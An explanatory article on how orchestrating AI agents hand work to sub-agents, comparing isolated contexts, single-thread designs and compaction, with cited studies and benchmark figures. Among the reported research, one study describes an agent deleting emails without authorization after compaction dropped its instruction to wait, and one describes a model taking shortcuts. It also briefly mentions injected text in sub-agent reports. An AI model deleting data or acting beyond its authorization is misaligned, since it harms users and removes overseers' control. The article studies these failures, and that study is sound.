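# Context isolation between orchestrating AI agents and their sub-agents, and the reasoning lost at the handoff

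## How an orchestrating agent hands work to sub-agents

In context isolation, one AI agent gives part of a task to another, and the two work in separate conversations. The orchestrator, which holds the user's task, writes a short instruction called the brief. The sub-agent does the work without seeing the conversation that led to the brief, then sends back one final message called the report. The orchestrator sees this report but none of the work in between. Anthropic and OpenAI both build this arrangement into their current coding tools.

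Most of the intermediate work that a sub-agent doesn't return to the orchestrator is clutter, such as file contents, search results and test logs. But it also includes any reasons the sub-agent wrote down for choosing one course over another, and a later decision may depend on them. Developers disagree about whether reducing the clutter is worth losing those reasons.

### An agent and its context window

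An agent is a language model using tools in a loop. The model takes in text and produces text, which can include requests to use tools, such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out each request, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes an answer with no tool request.

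Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *RobotUse*, a paper on agents that control robot arms, put one turn of this loop into a formula:

$$u_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g, h_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the command the agent issues at step $t$, $g$ is its goal, and $h_t$ is its history of earlier actions and what it observed after each. The model $\pi_\theta$, with trained parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability to every possible command, and $\sim$ means that the agent draws its command from those probabilities. The terms to the right of the bar, $g$ and $h_t$, matter most for delegation because a fact about the task that is missing from both cannot affect the next command, even if another agent has it.

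The history has to fit into the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* uses representative figures to simulate a session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a window of 200,000 tokens. About 7,850 tokens of instructions and settings load before the user types anything. The user then asks for a fix to a login bug, in 45 tokens. To find the bug, Claude reads four files totaling 6,900 tokens, roughly 150 times the length of the request, and their contents stay in the window after the bug is fixed.

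A long session therefore fills up mostly with material the agent looked at earlier. The harness can shorten the history by replacing older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI's *Subagents* uses the term "context pollution" for a problem that starts before then, when logs and exploration notes bury the session's requirements and decisions. Delegation keeps those logs and notes out of the orchestrator's window from the start.

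### One delegation, step by step

In the same simulated session, the user next asks Claude to have a sub-agent research how the code handles session timeouts, and then to fix it. The orchestrator starts the sub-agent with a tool call, much as it would open a file. The call contains a text brief, here 120 tokens long, that asks for little more than research into session timeout handling in this codebase. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude Code, the brief is the only content a developer can pass from parent to sub-agent. Anthropic therefore advises including any file paths, error messages and decisions the sub-agent needs in the brief.

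The orchestrator writes the brief even when the user picks the sub-agent by name. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the user's message goes to Claude, which writes the task prompt from it. A condition the user mentioned earlier therefore reaches the sub-agent only if the orchestrator includes it in the prompt.

The harness now opens a fresh conversation for the sub-agent, which runs its own agent loop. The sub-agent reads three sets of files, totaling 6,100 tokens, then writes a final message of 420 tokens. The harness returns this message to the orchestrator's context window as the result of the tool call, with a short trailer giving token counts and duration. The file contents and intermediate steps stay in the sub-agent's conversation. By default, the orchestrator doesn't wait for the result, because the sub-agent runs in the background and its report arrives in a later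 turn.

Claude Code scans a sub-agent's report before the main agent receives it, because the sub-agent may have read a web page containing text that imitates a system message or an instruction to the main agent. The harness defuses imitation tags with a backslash and may add a warning line at the top. Anthropic notes that it never removes or rewords the sub-agent's text. Anything missing from a completed report was therefore already missing when the sub-agent finished writing it.

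A brief and a report can be enough. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes an example from work on his weblog's code. An Explore sub-agent, which Claude Code supplies for searching a codebase without changing it, looked for the code that displays changes between versions of a chapter. Its report gave the file, the line numbers and the library function involved, and Willison found that it held every detail the orchestrator needed to start editing. The format suited the task because a question like "where is this and how does it work" can be answered in a few hundred tokens, and the orchestrator seldom needs to know which files were irrelevant.

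### What the sub-agent starts with

An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent starts a fresh conversation with some context already in it. The table lists that context and what stays with the orchestrator. The exception is a fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the orchestrator's whole conversation.

| In the sub-agent's context at the start | Only in the orchestrator's context |
| :- | :- |
| Its own system prompt (standing instructions for its role), with details such as the working directory | The orchestrator's system prompt |
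| The brief | The conversation with the user so far |
| Project instructions, from files named CLAUDE.md | Tool results, including every file already read |
| Definitions of the tools it may use | Notes the main agent saved in earlier sessions |
| A snapshot of the state of the code repository | Skills (packaged instructions) already in use |

Several of these entries have exceptions. A developer can load chosen skills into a sub-agent in advance or give it its own memory directory. Explore and Plan, a sub-agent that gathers information before the main agent proposes a plan, start without the project instructions or the repository snapshot, to keep research fast and cheap. Anthropic reasons that most rules need not reach these two because the main conversation still has the full instructions when it reads their results. The user should restate any rule they must follow, such as an order to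 ignore a certain directory. Omitting the instructions seems reasonable for a search but would be risky for a sub-agent that writes code. Claude Code does load them for its general-purpose sub-agent and, unless the developer opts out, for custom ones.

Two sub-agents working in parallel cannot read each other's conversations, and each brief is specific to its task. This makes the project instructions in the CLAUDE.md files important, because they are likely the only text about the project that both sub-agents share. A convention written there reaches both without the orchestrator having to remember to include it in each brief.

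The isolation also applies to text but not to files on disk. A sub-agent starts in the orchestrator's working directory and edits the same files everyone else will open, unless a developer gives it a separate copy of the repository. The orchestrator can therefore also read the sub-agent's code in full by opening those files, but it won't find the discussion that produced the code unless the sub-agent recorded it in a comment.

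The orchestrator often condenses a sub-agent's report again when answering the user, and a developer who wants the sub-agent's exact words passed on has to ask for that in the main agent's instructions. Sub-agents can also start their own sub-agents, by default down to three layers below the main conversation. A discovery made at the bottom layer then passes through three reports before it reaches the orchestrator, and a fourth retelling before it reaches the user. By default, up to 20 sub-agents can run at once, and all their reports go into the context windows that delegation is meant to keep small.

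### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's design has the same basic structure. In OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide for the GPT-5.6 models, a root agent starts sub-agents that each maintain their own context, and each sub-agent's final answer goes directly to its parent. A newer guide with the same title, for GPT-6 Astra, keeps the separate contexts and explicitly states that the main agent and its sub-agents share one filesystem. OpenAI also tells users of Codex, its coding tool, that sub-agents return summaries instead of raw intermediate output.

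The two companies differ in how much of the orchestrator's history a new sub-agent receives by default. OpenAI's root agent can pass on all of its history, the last few turns, or none. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2*, Codex copies the entire history if the call leaves this setting out. A Claude Code sub-agent starts without the history unless the orchestrator asks for a fork. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, offers standing instructions that tell the Codex agent to pass no history by default, because the poster found no configuration option that would do so. In OpenClaw, a third agent program, sub-agents usually start without the history, and the program's manual, *Tool reference*, recommends copying the conversation only sparingly.

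So a sub-agent sometimes has more than the brief to work from, and a claim about sub-agents in general may be true of one product's defaults but not another's. Products differ less in what sub-agents return to the orchestrator. Even a fork that starts with the orchestrator's full history returns only its final result.

### The update rule

Lee and colleagues give the upward direction an exact form. Their system, RobotUse, has a main agent that plans in words and a sub-agent that looks at camera images, picks points and gripper positions, and passes them to ordinary robot software for execution. Each delegation begins with a new list of messages that holds only a prompt for the sub-agent's role and the delegated task. When the sub-agent returns, the main agent's history changes like this:

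$$H_{i+1} = H_i \oplus \left(g_i, \rho(h^{(i)})\right)$$

$H_i$ and $H_{i+1}$ are the main agent's histories before and after delegation $i$. The subgoal $g_i$ is the brief the main agent gave the sub-agent. $h^{(i)}$ is the sub-agent's complete local history, including the brief, each image it examined, and each grasp it tried and gave up on. The function $\rho$ turns that history into a report, which in RobotUse covers the outcome, the reason for it, and any open problems. $\oplus$ means "append". The main history therefore grows by one subgoal and one report per delegation, however long the sub-agent worked.

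How much this saves depends on the task. Lee and colleagues measured it on 40 simulated tabletop tasks, running each three times with sub-agents and three times with a single agent that did everything in one continuous conversation, using the same model and tools. Both versions needed about 41 model calls per attempt. The average call took in 13,070 tokens with sub-agents and 55,010 without them, because every abandoned grasp stayed in the single agent's history and went back into the model at each later step. The version with sub-agents also succeeded slightly more often, in 54 of 120 attempts against 49, though a gap that small could easily be chance.

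Two different local histories can produce the same report under $\rho$. For example, the sub-agent may have weighed two options and had a good reason for its choice, or it may have taken the first thing that worked. If the report is the same, the main agent's next history $H_{i+1}$ is identical in both cases and, by the formula for a single step, so are the probabilities of everything it might do next. The main agent cannot respond to the difference unless it discovers it some other way, such as by opening the files the sub-agent wrote or asking it a further question, and the report gives it no reason to do so.

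The sub-agent's context is also isolated from the main agent's. In RobotUse, the sub-agent chooses its actions from the subgoal, its local history and a playbook, a document of lessons from earlier attempts that both agents receive in part. The main history $H_i$ is not an input to that choice, so it can influence the sub-agent only through what the main agent puts into the brief. The playbook is roughly equivalent to CLAUDE.md in Claude Code. Both are shared, but they contain standing guidance rather than the reasoning behind the current task.

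### A billing service with two clocks

This can go wrong even when no agent makes an obvious mistake. In an invented example, a company asks an orchestrator to build a billing service. The orchestrator gives sub-agent A the code that calculates when an invoice is due, and sub-agent B the code that prints the invoice. Neither the briefs nor the project instructions mention time zones.

A computes due dates in UTC. An invoice issued on 2 March with thirty days to pay falls due at 23:59 UTC on 1 April. B prints every date in the customer's local time, a sensible choice for an invoice. For a customer in Auckland, the deadline is 12:59 p.m. on 2 April, so B prints "due 2 April". The customer pays at 3 p.m. that day and is charged a late fee.

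Both sub-agents' tests pass. A's tests check that the stored time is correct, which it is. B's test customer lives in Reykjavik, where local time equals UTC all year, so B's tests can't detect a mix-up between the two.

A's work came to 62,000 tokens: the existing payment code, the database layout, two drafts and several test runs. Its 300-token report lists the files A changed, names the function that computes due dates and states that all tests pass. B did 45,000 tokens of work and returned a 250-token report. The orchestrator has received 550 tokens from 107,000 tokens of work, or about 0.5%, and neither report mentions time zones.

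| Invented figures | Tokens of work | Tokens in the report | Work per token of report |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Sub-agent A, due dates | 62,000 | 300 | 207 |
| Sub-agent B, printed invoices | 45,000 | 250 | 180 |
| Both | 107,000 | 550 | 195 |

These ratios are much steeper than in Anthropic's simulated session, where 6,100 tokens of files became a 420-token report, or about 15 to 1. A steep ratio is not itself the problem, since nearly all of the 62,000 tokens are file contents and test output that the orchestrator is better off without. The report had room for a sentence such as "due dates are stored as 23:59 UTC", which would have taken about a dozen tokens. A left it out because nothing marked it as worth reporting. The use of UTC was an implicit decision, one that an agent makes by acting, in this case by writing a line of code, and never states as a choice. B's use of local time was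 another. Each decision is reasonable alone, and the fault comes only from combining them, but no single agent had both in its context.

### Three ways to lose a rationale

When the late fee is discovered, someone will want to know why A used UTC. The answer may be "lost" in any of three senses, each of which needs a different remedy.

Suppose that halfway through its work, A wrote that due dates should be in UTC to match the times in the existing payment table, but left this out of its report. The orchestrator's context then lacks the reason, which is enough to cause the bug. The reason is still in A's transcript, the stored record of its messages and tool calls. Claude Code keeps these transcripts in separate files, for 30 days by default, so an engineer could find the reason there. The orchestrator could also have asked A while the work was going on, since Claude Code can resume most finished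 sub-agents with their history intact. Neither step would have been necessary if A had included the reason in its report.

The remark may instead have existed only while A was running. If the retention period has passed, or the system never saved that part of the model's output, no stored record contains the rationale. Some of this is outside the developer's control. In its guide for GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows messages between agents reaching the developer's application encrypted, and says that summaries of the model's reasoning are unavailable while the multi-agent feature is on. Under the newer guide, developers can retrieve each sub-agent's history. Either way, fuller records have to be saved before anything goes wrong, because an engineer investigating the late fee cannot recover text that nobody kept.

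A may also never have written the remark. In that case, it wrote a line of code that uses UTC, perhaps because the code around it did, but no sentence about time zones appears anywhere in its 62,000 tokens. A complete transcript would show the engineer what A had read and what it did next, which might support a good guess at the reason. The engineer could also resume A and ask. Its explanation could well be correct, but A would be composing it after the fact from the same transcript that the engineer can read.

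## The case for keeping every decision in one thread

The late fee in the billing example came from two reasonable decisions that no agent saw together. Because of failures like this, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argues that decisions should not be divided among agents. Yan made this argument in a June 2025 blog post, "Don't Build Multi-Agents", which *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes at length, and again that year in a conversation with Jason Liu, written up as *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). The advice comes from trial and error at Cognition, and Yan supports it with examples rather than measurements, so its value depends on whether the examples describe a general mechanism.

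### Two principles

Yan's first principle is to "share context, and share full agent traces, not just individual messages", where a trace is a transcript. By this standard, the short brief is a defect. By the time an orchestrator in a real product delegates a subtask, it has usually talked with the user over several turns and called a number of tools. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, explains that all of this affects how the subtask should be read. A sub-agent that receives only the subtask has to guess at the rest. Yan compares this to a game of telephone, and expects more details to go missing as the conversation gets longer and the subtasks get subtler.

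The second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". Sub-agent A's use of UTC was one such decision. Yan thinks developers should by default rule out any design that breaks either principle.

Sharing transcripts fixes the problem of one agent knowing something and not passing it on. But agents can still make conflicting decisions after each has passed on everything it knows, and Yan's main example shows the difference between the two problems.

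### Flappy Bird, built twice

Flappy Bird is a mobile game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. An orchestrator splits the job of building a copy among sub-agents. One is told to make a moving background with green pipes and hit boxes, the areas that register a collision. Another is told to make a bird that the player can move up and down. Each sub-agent receives only its own subtask.

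One sub-agent returns a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., which also has green pipes. The other returns a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. A third agent now has to combine them. Both sub-agents followed their briefs, but the orchestrator didn't tell them the game was Flappy Bird, and knowing that would have settled most of the questions.

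Yan says a sub-agent should see everything the main agent saw and did, which a fork provides. *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, an essay on the dispute, describes two sub-agents that both have the full original task but still draw the pipes and the bird for Flappy Bird in different visual styles. In software, Yan expects parallel agents to use different APIs or duplicate code.

This is the stronger of the two arguments, because no improvement to the brief would have helped. A critic can fairly answer the Mario background example by saying that the orchestrator should have written a better handoff. On the second attempt the handoff was complete, but nobody had decided on a drawing style when the agents started, so the history contained no decision for them to copy. Each agent then chose a style without seeing the other's choice.

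The notation for a single agent step makes the difference plain. Let $H$ be the history both agents receive, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ their subtasks. Working in parallel, they make their choices $a$ and $b$ like this:

$$a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g_A, H) \qquad b \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g_B, H)$$

A's choice $a$ appears nowhere in the expression for $b$, however long $H$ is. If B starts after A has finished, and receives A's transcript $h_A$, the expression changes:

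$$b \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g_B, H, h_A)$$

B can still choose badly, but it now has something to match.

How often parallel agents clash depends on how many unspoken choices they share and how predictable the model is. If each choice has two options and each agent independently picks the usual one with probability $p$, two agents agree on a choice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. With $p = 0.9$, they agree on one choice 82% of the time, but on all ten of ten choices only about 14% of the time. With $p = 0.99$, they agree on all ten about 82% of the time. These numbers are invented, and two copies of the same model do share many habits, which favors splitting the work. But shared habits don't prevent clashes when the subtasks themselves favor different choices. For example, an agent that stores times may normally use UTC, while one that prints dates may normally use local time.

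Copying the orchestrator's history to both sub-agents would not have prevented the late fee either, since nobody had mentioned time zones. A single agent that wrote the due-date code and then the invoice printer would have had its UTC line in context when it chose how to print the date, though it might still have missed the problem. Shared files give parallel agents a little of this benefit, but B can learn about UTC from A's file only after A has written the line, and only if B opens the file.

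### The small model that misread its instructions

Yan also points to an earlier case in which two models worked in sequence rather than in parallel. In 2024 many large models were bad at producing diffs, the formatted lists of line changes that a program can apply to a file. Developers of coding tools, including Cognition, worked around this with an "edit-apply" model. The large model described the change in prose, and a small model rewrote the whole file to match. The small model often misinterpreted the description, sometimes because of a very slight ambiguity, and made the wrong edit. Yan told Liu that when users complained about botched edits, the cause was often a detail the large model had left out. By mid-2025 a single model more often decided on an edit and made it in one action.

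The precedent is good evidence that a brief can fail even when two models have only one edit to agree on. It is weaker evidence about today's sub-agents, which are often as capable as their orchestrators. The model that misread the briefs was the less capable of the two, and Yan gives no error rates, so some of its mistakes may have come from lack of ability rather than missing context.

Yan's deeper worry is about the agent writing the brief. A good engineer keeps track of what a colleague does and doesn't know, and Yan thought the models of 2025 couldn't do this well. Kellogg, in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, also takes the post to mean that language models have trouble telling which facts another agent will need. Yan expected them to improve at this as agents got better at communicating with people. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), Cognition (2026) had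 added a few multi-agent flows to Devin by April 2026 but kept writes single-threaded.

### The two designs Yan offers instead

The simpler alternative is a single-threaded design, in which all the work happens in one continuous context and each part starts after the previous one ends. A developer can still divide the work among several agents, as long as they take turns and each one receives a full record of what the earlier ones did. The user should feel that there is one continuous decision-maker.

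Long tasks eventually overflow the context window, so Yan proposes adding a second model solely to compress the history into its key details, events and decisions. Yan warns that this is hard to get right. Cognition fine-tuned a smaller model to do this, and Yan told Liu that the effort made sense because the company wants Devin to take on ever harder engineering work. Devin also plans at the start, reading the code and committing to a structure, so that it has less to re-summarize later.

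Neither design forbids every sub-agent. Yan approved of Claude Code as it worked in June 2025, when a sub-agent never ran in parallel with the main agent and usually answered a question without writing code. This kept the details of the investigation out of the main agent's history while leaving the decisions there. Claude Code now has sub-agents that run in the background and edit files. Yan saw some danger even in sub-agents that only read, because two of them can return contradictory answers and the main agent hasn't seen what either was looking at.

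Kellogg objects that a model which compresses context is already a second agent. The compressor reads a long history and returns a short one, and the agent making the decisions has to work from the short version. Yan's second principle still holds, since the compressor doesn't write any code that could clash with the main agent's, but the first is broken because the decision-maker no longer has its own full trace.

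### What compaction takes out of a single thread

Products without a specially trained compressor do the same job with ordinary compaction, usually by asking the working model to summarize itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the step as:

$$\hat{H}^t = C(H^t) \quad \text{when} \quad \ell(H^t) \geq \alpha L_{\max}$$

Here $\ell(H^t)$ is the length of the history in tokens after turn $t$, $L_{\max}$ is the context limit, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the limit that triggers compaction. The compactor $C$ replaces the history with a shorter text $\hat{H}^t$. This is nearly the same operation as $\rho$, which turns a sub-agent's history into a report, so a compacted thread is in effect two agents in sequence with a brief between them. The consequence is also the same. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that discarded information no longer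 reaches the model, so the agent can make decisions that are inconsistent with the original conversation. For example, an agent that settled on UTC in the morning could print local time in the afternoon.

Wang and colleagues showed that compacting an agent's context can do damage. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary. A scripted message then told the agent to carry on, but did not authorize any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction to wait. When they restated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. The lost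 instruction therefore explains much of the problem, but not all of it.

In a larger set of tests by Wang and colleagues, compactors kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Current products probably lose less, because most of the compactors tested were small open-weight models or cruder methods. The researchers also inserted the instructions into long conversations, many stitched together from unrelated ones.

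In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on longer work. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy it could run but not read. The prompt set three rules against cheating: the agent could not copy the original, could not use the internet, and had to write an original implementation. The agent saw these rules at the start, and after that only if its own summaries repeated them.

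| Compaction in the run | Average number of the three rules missing from the summary |
| :- | -: |
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

The loss compounds because the agent writes each summary from the previous one, so a rule that drops out doesn't come back. A sub-agent's report, by contrast, is normally condensed only once per layer. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of about half a rule of the three rules per summary, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, even though the prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. The agent can't simply catch the mistake because, according to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), errors in a summary can't be detected from the summary alone.

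Yet the agents kept doing good work. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. GPT-5.4 still performed well even in runs with 16 or more compactions. They suggest that this is because the goal is fixed and the work so far is on disk, where the agent can reread it, whereas rules about how to work exist only in the conversation. They found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Compaction dropped 6% of users' requirements about what to build, but about 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone.

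A single thread that compacts its history has a decent chance of keeping its decisions, which helps Yan's case, but a much poorer chance of keeping its rationale, which hurts it. An implicit decision usually leaves a mark in a file. The line that uses UTC is still there after compaction, so the agent can find it and stay consistent with it. The reason for using UTC isn't in the file unless the agent wrote it in a comment.

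Neither group of researchers counted lost reasons directly. Salle and colleagues came closest when they deleted the model's written reasoning before it summarized its work. On replicating machine-learning papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4 also fell to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to 0.18, again with no clear effect on Opus. These numbers are rough, since they come from three papers with two runs of each, but they suggest that the compressor matters a great deal for some models, which fits Yan's warning, and that a cheap general-purpose model may be a poor substitute for one trained for the job.

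Saving the complete history to a file before each compaction didn't raise scores either. The agent could have looked up anything it had lost, but an agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has no particular reason to look for it.

### The cost of staying in one thread

A single thread also has to carry everything it has done, and long contexts can degrade a model's judgment well before the window is full. *The model that learned to worry* describes a variant of this problem that Cognition found when it rebuilt Devin on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rushed and took shortcuts when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, and its estimates were consistently wrong.

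Keeping every decision in one thread also takes longer. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an account of one coding session, reports that three tasks took around twelve minutes in parallel and estimates that they would have taken closer to twenty-five in sequence. One session proves little about how much time parallel work typically saves, but it almost certainly saves some. Yan accepts the delay for the sake of reliability.

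The same session shows the drawback of applying Yan's first principle literally. The orchestrator suggested checking on the running agents, and the tool it used brought a background agent's entire raw transcript into the main conversation, adding tens of thousands of tokens of tool output and intermediate reasoning. Full traces preserve the reasons, but they also bring back all the clutter that delegation was supposed to keep out. Yan's compressor is meant to keep the reasons without the clutter, and the compaction results show how difficult that is.

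### Would a better orchestrator have prevented it?

Within days of Yan's post, Cosine's technology chief, Pandelis Zembashis, published *You Should Build Multi-Agents*, which calls the Flappy Bird example a "straw man". It says a real system has an orchestrator that keeps the global context and holds the sub-agents to a shared vision. A competent orchestrator would have told both agents which game they were copying, what style to draw in and how big the bird should be. Willison had a model do part of an orchestrator's job by asking it to break a plugin for a database tool into ten tasks for parallel coding agents. The tasks were realistic, and the model reasoned through the dependencies between them.

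Cosine's evidence is its own product, AutoPM, which scored 72% on SWE-Lancer Diamond, a benchmark built from paid freelance programming jobs. That score refutes the claim that multi-agent systems always fail. It is much weaker evidence that coordination between agents helps, because Cosine gives no score for a single agent using the same models on the same jobs. Cosine also sells a competitor to Cognition's Devin, and Cognition has just as much of a stake in the opposite conclusion.

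As a reply to the first Flappy Bird attempt, the objection seems right.

The second attempt is harder to answer. Yan doesn't seem to have replied to Cosine directly, but the likely answer, from the conversation with Liu, is that a great many actions carry implicit decisions, and every one of those decisions has to reach all the other agents. In April 2026 Yan again named style and edge cases among the things that parallel agents decide implicitly. An orchestrator can specify the choices it foresees, but the choices that conflict are mostly ones nobody thought to specify, like the time zones in the billing service.

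An orchestrator that specifies everything has made all the decisions itself, in one thread, and its sub-agents only carry out written instructions, like the edit-apply model. A better reply for Cosine would be that the orchestrator only needs to specify the choices that affect more than one agent's part. Human programmers have worked this way for decades, agreeing on interfaces and leaving the rest to whoever writes each module.

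The disagreement is about whether an orchestrator can list those shared choices before the work starts. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two agents write parts of the same program. Fuller specifications helped a lot, but the pair still did much worse than a single agent, though Chacón Sartori had deliberately given the two agents opposing habits.

Yan's argument is strongest for code, where one agent's work can depend on a line that another agent wrote but didn't mention. It has little force for jobs that involve hardly any shared choices. If an orchestrator wants the board members of a hundred companies, for example, a sub-agent looking up one company makes no decisions that the agent looking up the next one has to follow.

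## The case for giving each worker its own context

Anthropic makes its case for isolation in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), which describes Research, a Claude feature that searches the web and a user's own documents to answer long questions. One test was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent searched slowly, one step after another, and failed to find the answer, but an orchestrator that divided the question among sub-agents got it right.

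### Search as compression

Anthropic argues that "the essence of search is compression". A search agent keeps only a small part of what it reads. If each sub-agent reads in its own context window and passes on only what matters, the orchestrator can draw on far more text than would fit in its own window. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's advice, a typical sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a report of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

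A rough calculation shows how much room this creates. Let $L_{\max}$ be every agent's context limit, and $s$ the combined length of one brief and one report. The orchestrator has room for at most $L_{\max}/s$ delegations, and each sub-agent can read up to $L_{\max}-s$ tokens, so together the sub-agents can read

$$\frac{L_{\max}}{s}\,(L_{\max}-s) \approx \frac{L_{\max}^2}{s}$$

With a limit of 200,000 tokens and $s$ at 2,000, the orchestrator can delegate 100 times and the team can read nearly 20 million tokens, about a hundred times what one window holds. No real system gets that far, since the orchestrator also needs room for the user's request and its own thinking. A single agent can also read more than one window's worth by compacting as it goes. But the formula explains the pressure to keep reports short, because doubling $s$ halves what the team can read. Willison (2025), who had been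 skeptical of multi-agent systems until this post, saw getting around the 200,000-token limit as their key benefit.

Anthropic also expects separate context windows to reduce path dependency, the tendency of early findings to steer later work. A sub-agent that hasn't seen another's mistake is less likely to repeat it. This is nearly the opposite of Yan's first principle, that developers should show every agent everything.

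Both can be right, because conflicts between sub-agents have different effects in research and in coding. If two sub-agents return different founding dates for a company, the orchestrator learns that the date is uncertain and can have someone check the sources. But a program breaks if the sub-agents writing it store dates in different formats.

### How the research system works

The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, first plans its approach and saves the plan to memory outside its context window, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then writes the briefs and starts the sub-agents, usually three to five at once.

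Anthropic published the prompts behind each step, and *Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的* (Chiao, 2025), a Chinese translation of the post, reproduces them in English. Each sub-agent sets a budget of tool calls and then searches, considering after each result what is still missing. The system shuts it down if it exceeds 20 tool calls or about 100 sources. Anthropic asks sub-agents to be detailed in their process but more concise in their reports.

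The orchestrator reads the reports and decides whether they answer the question. If they don't, it can start more sub-agents or change its strategy. Once it has enough information, it writes the answer itself, because the prompt forbids delegating that step.

The orchestrator writes the answer without citations, and the answer then goes to a citation agent along with the source documents. The citation agent adds a citation wherever a document directly supports a claim, and the system rejects its output if it has changed the underlying text. Because the citation agent looks for supporting documents after the answer is written, the document it cites may not be the one a sub-agent relied on, though it usually will be.

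Early versions of Anthropic's system had trouble judging how much effort a question deserved. They started as many as 50 sub-agents for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic then wrote rough quotas into the prompts: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten sub-agents for complex research.

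### What a brief has to contain

At first Anthropic let the orchestrator write briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then explored the 2021 automotive chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. All three interpretations of the brief were reasonable. Anthropic concluded that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

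The published prompts include a model brief on the same subject, which runs to a long paragraph.

| Part of the brief | What the model brief specifies |
| :- | :- |
| Objective | The semiconductor supply crisis and its status as of 2025 |
| Output format | A dense report of facts, with timelines and figures where available |
| Tools and sources | Web search and page fetching; chipmakers' quarterly reports, industry forecasts and government sites, with original sources ahead of news aggregators |
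| Task boundaries | A focus on current bottlenecks, new factory capacity, geopolitics and forecasts of when supply will meet demand |

The brief is weakest on boundaries. A focus on 2025 would probably have kept the first sub-agent away from the 2021 crisis, but the brief has no information about the other sub-agents' tasks. Two sub-agents with similar briefs could still do the same searches, so the orchestrator has to prevent overlap when it divides the question.

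Anthropic's prompts also instruct the orchestrator to include relevant background on the user's question and to explain how the sub-agent's part fits the plan. That instruction would have fixed the first Flappy Bird attempt, in which neither sub-agent knew what game it was building. But the prompts also call for describing everything needed in as few words as possible. This requires the orchestrator to know what another agent needs, a skill Yan thought the models of 2025 lacked.

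Lecture slides from UT Austin turn the four parts into a form with one field for each. In the example, a sub-agent has to find out why a schedule PDF is out of date. Under the output field, it must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix. Under the boundaries field, it must stop after 12 minutes or one testable cause. An orchestrator can use the output field to request reasons, as this one does by requesting evidence. The example doesn't require the sub-agent to list the other causes it ruled out, though one more line would add that.

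### What the 2025 figures measured

On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a multi-agent system with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Sonnet 4 was cheaper and generally weaker than Opus 4, so the gain didn't come from using better models.

The size of the gain is hard to interpret because Anthropic gives neither the two scores nor the number of questions. A 90.2% relative gain could be a rise from 20 points to 38 or from 50 to 95. Anthropic also says the advantage is greatest on "breadth-first" queries, which split into independent directions, so the result depends on how many of those the evaluation contained.

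The team also used many more tokens to get its advantage. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. By those averages, a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. The 90.2% figure doesn't show whether a single agent with the same token budget would have performed as well.

Anthropic itself mostly credits token use. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, which tests agents' ability to find obscure information on the web, three factors explained 95% of the variance in performance. Token use alone explained 80%, and the other two factors were the number of tool calls and the choice of model.

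Separate windows let a system use more tokens than fit in one window, and systems that used more tokens tended to do better. This correlation doesn't show that tokens are more useful in an isolated context than in a shared one. A better model can also replace some of the extra tokens. Upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the token budget of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

These results come from mid-2025 models. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports the model's BrowseComp scores alone and in a team, and R&D World (2026) collected both scores for two later models.

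| BrowseComp score | Single agent | Multi-agent | Reduction in failures |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |

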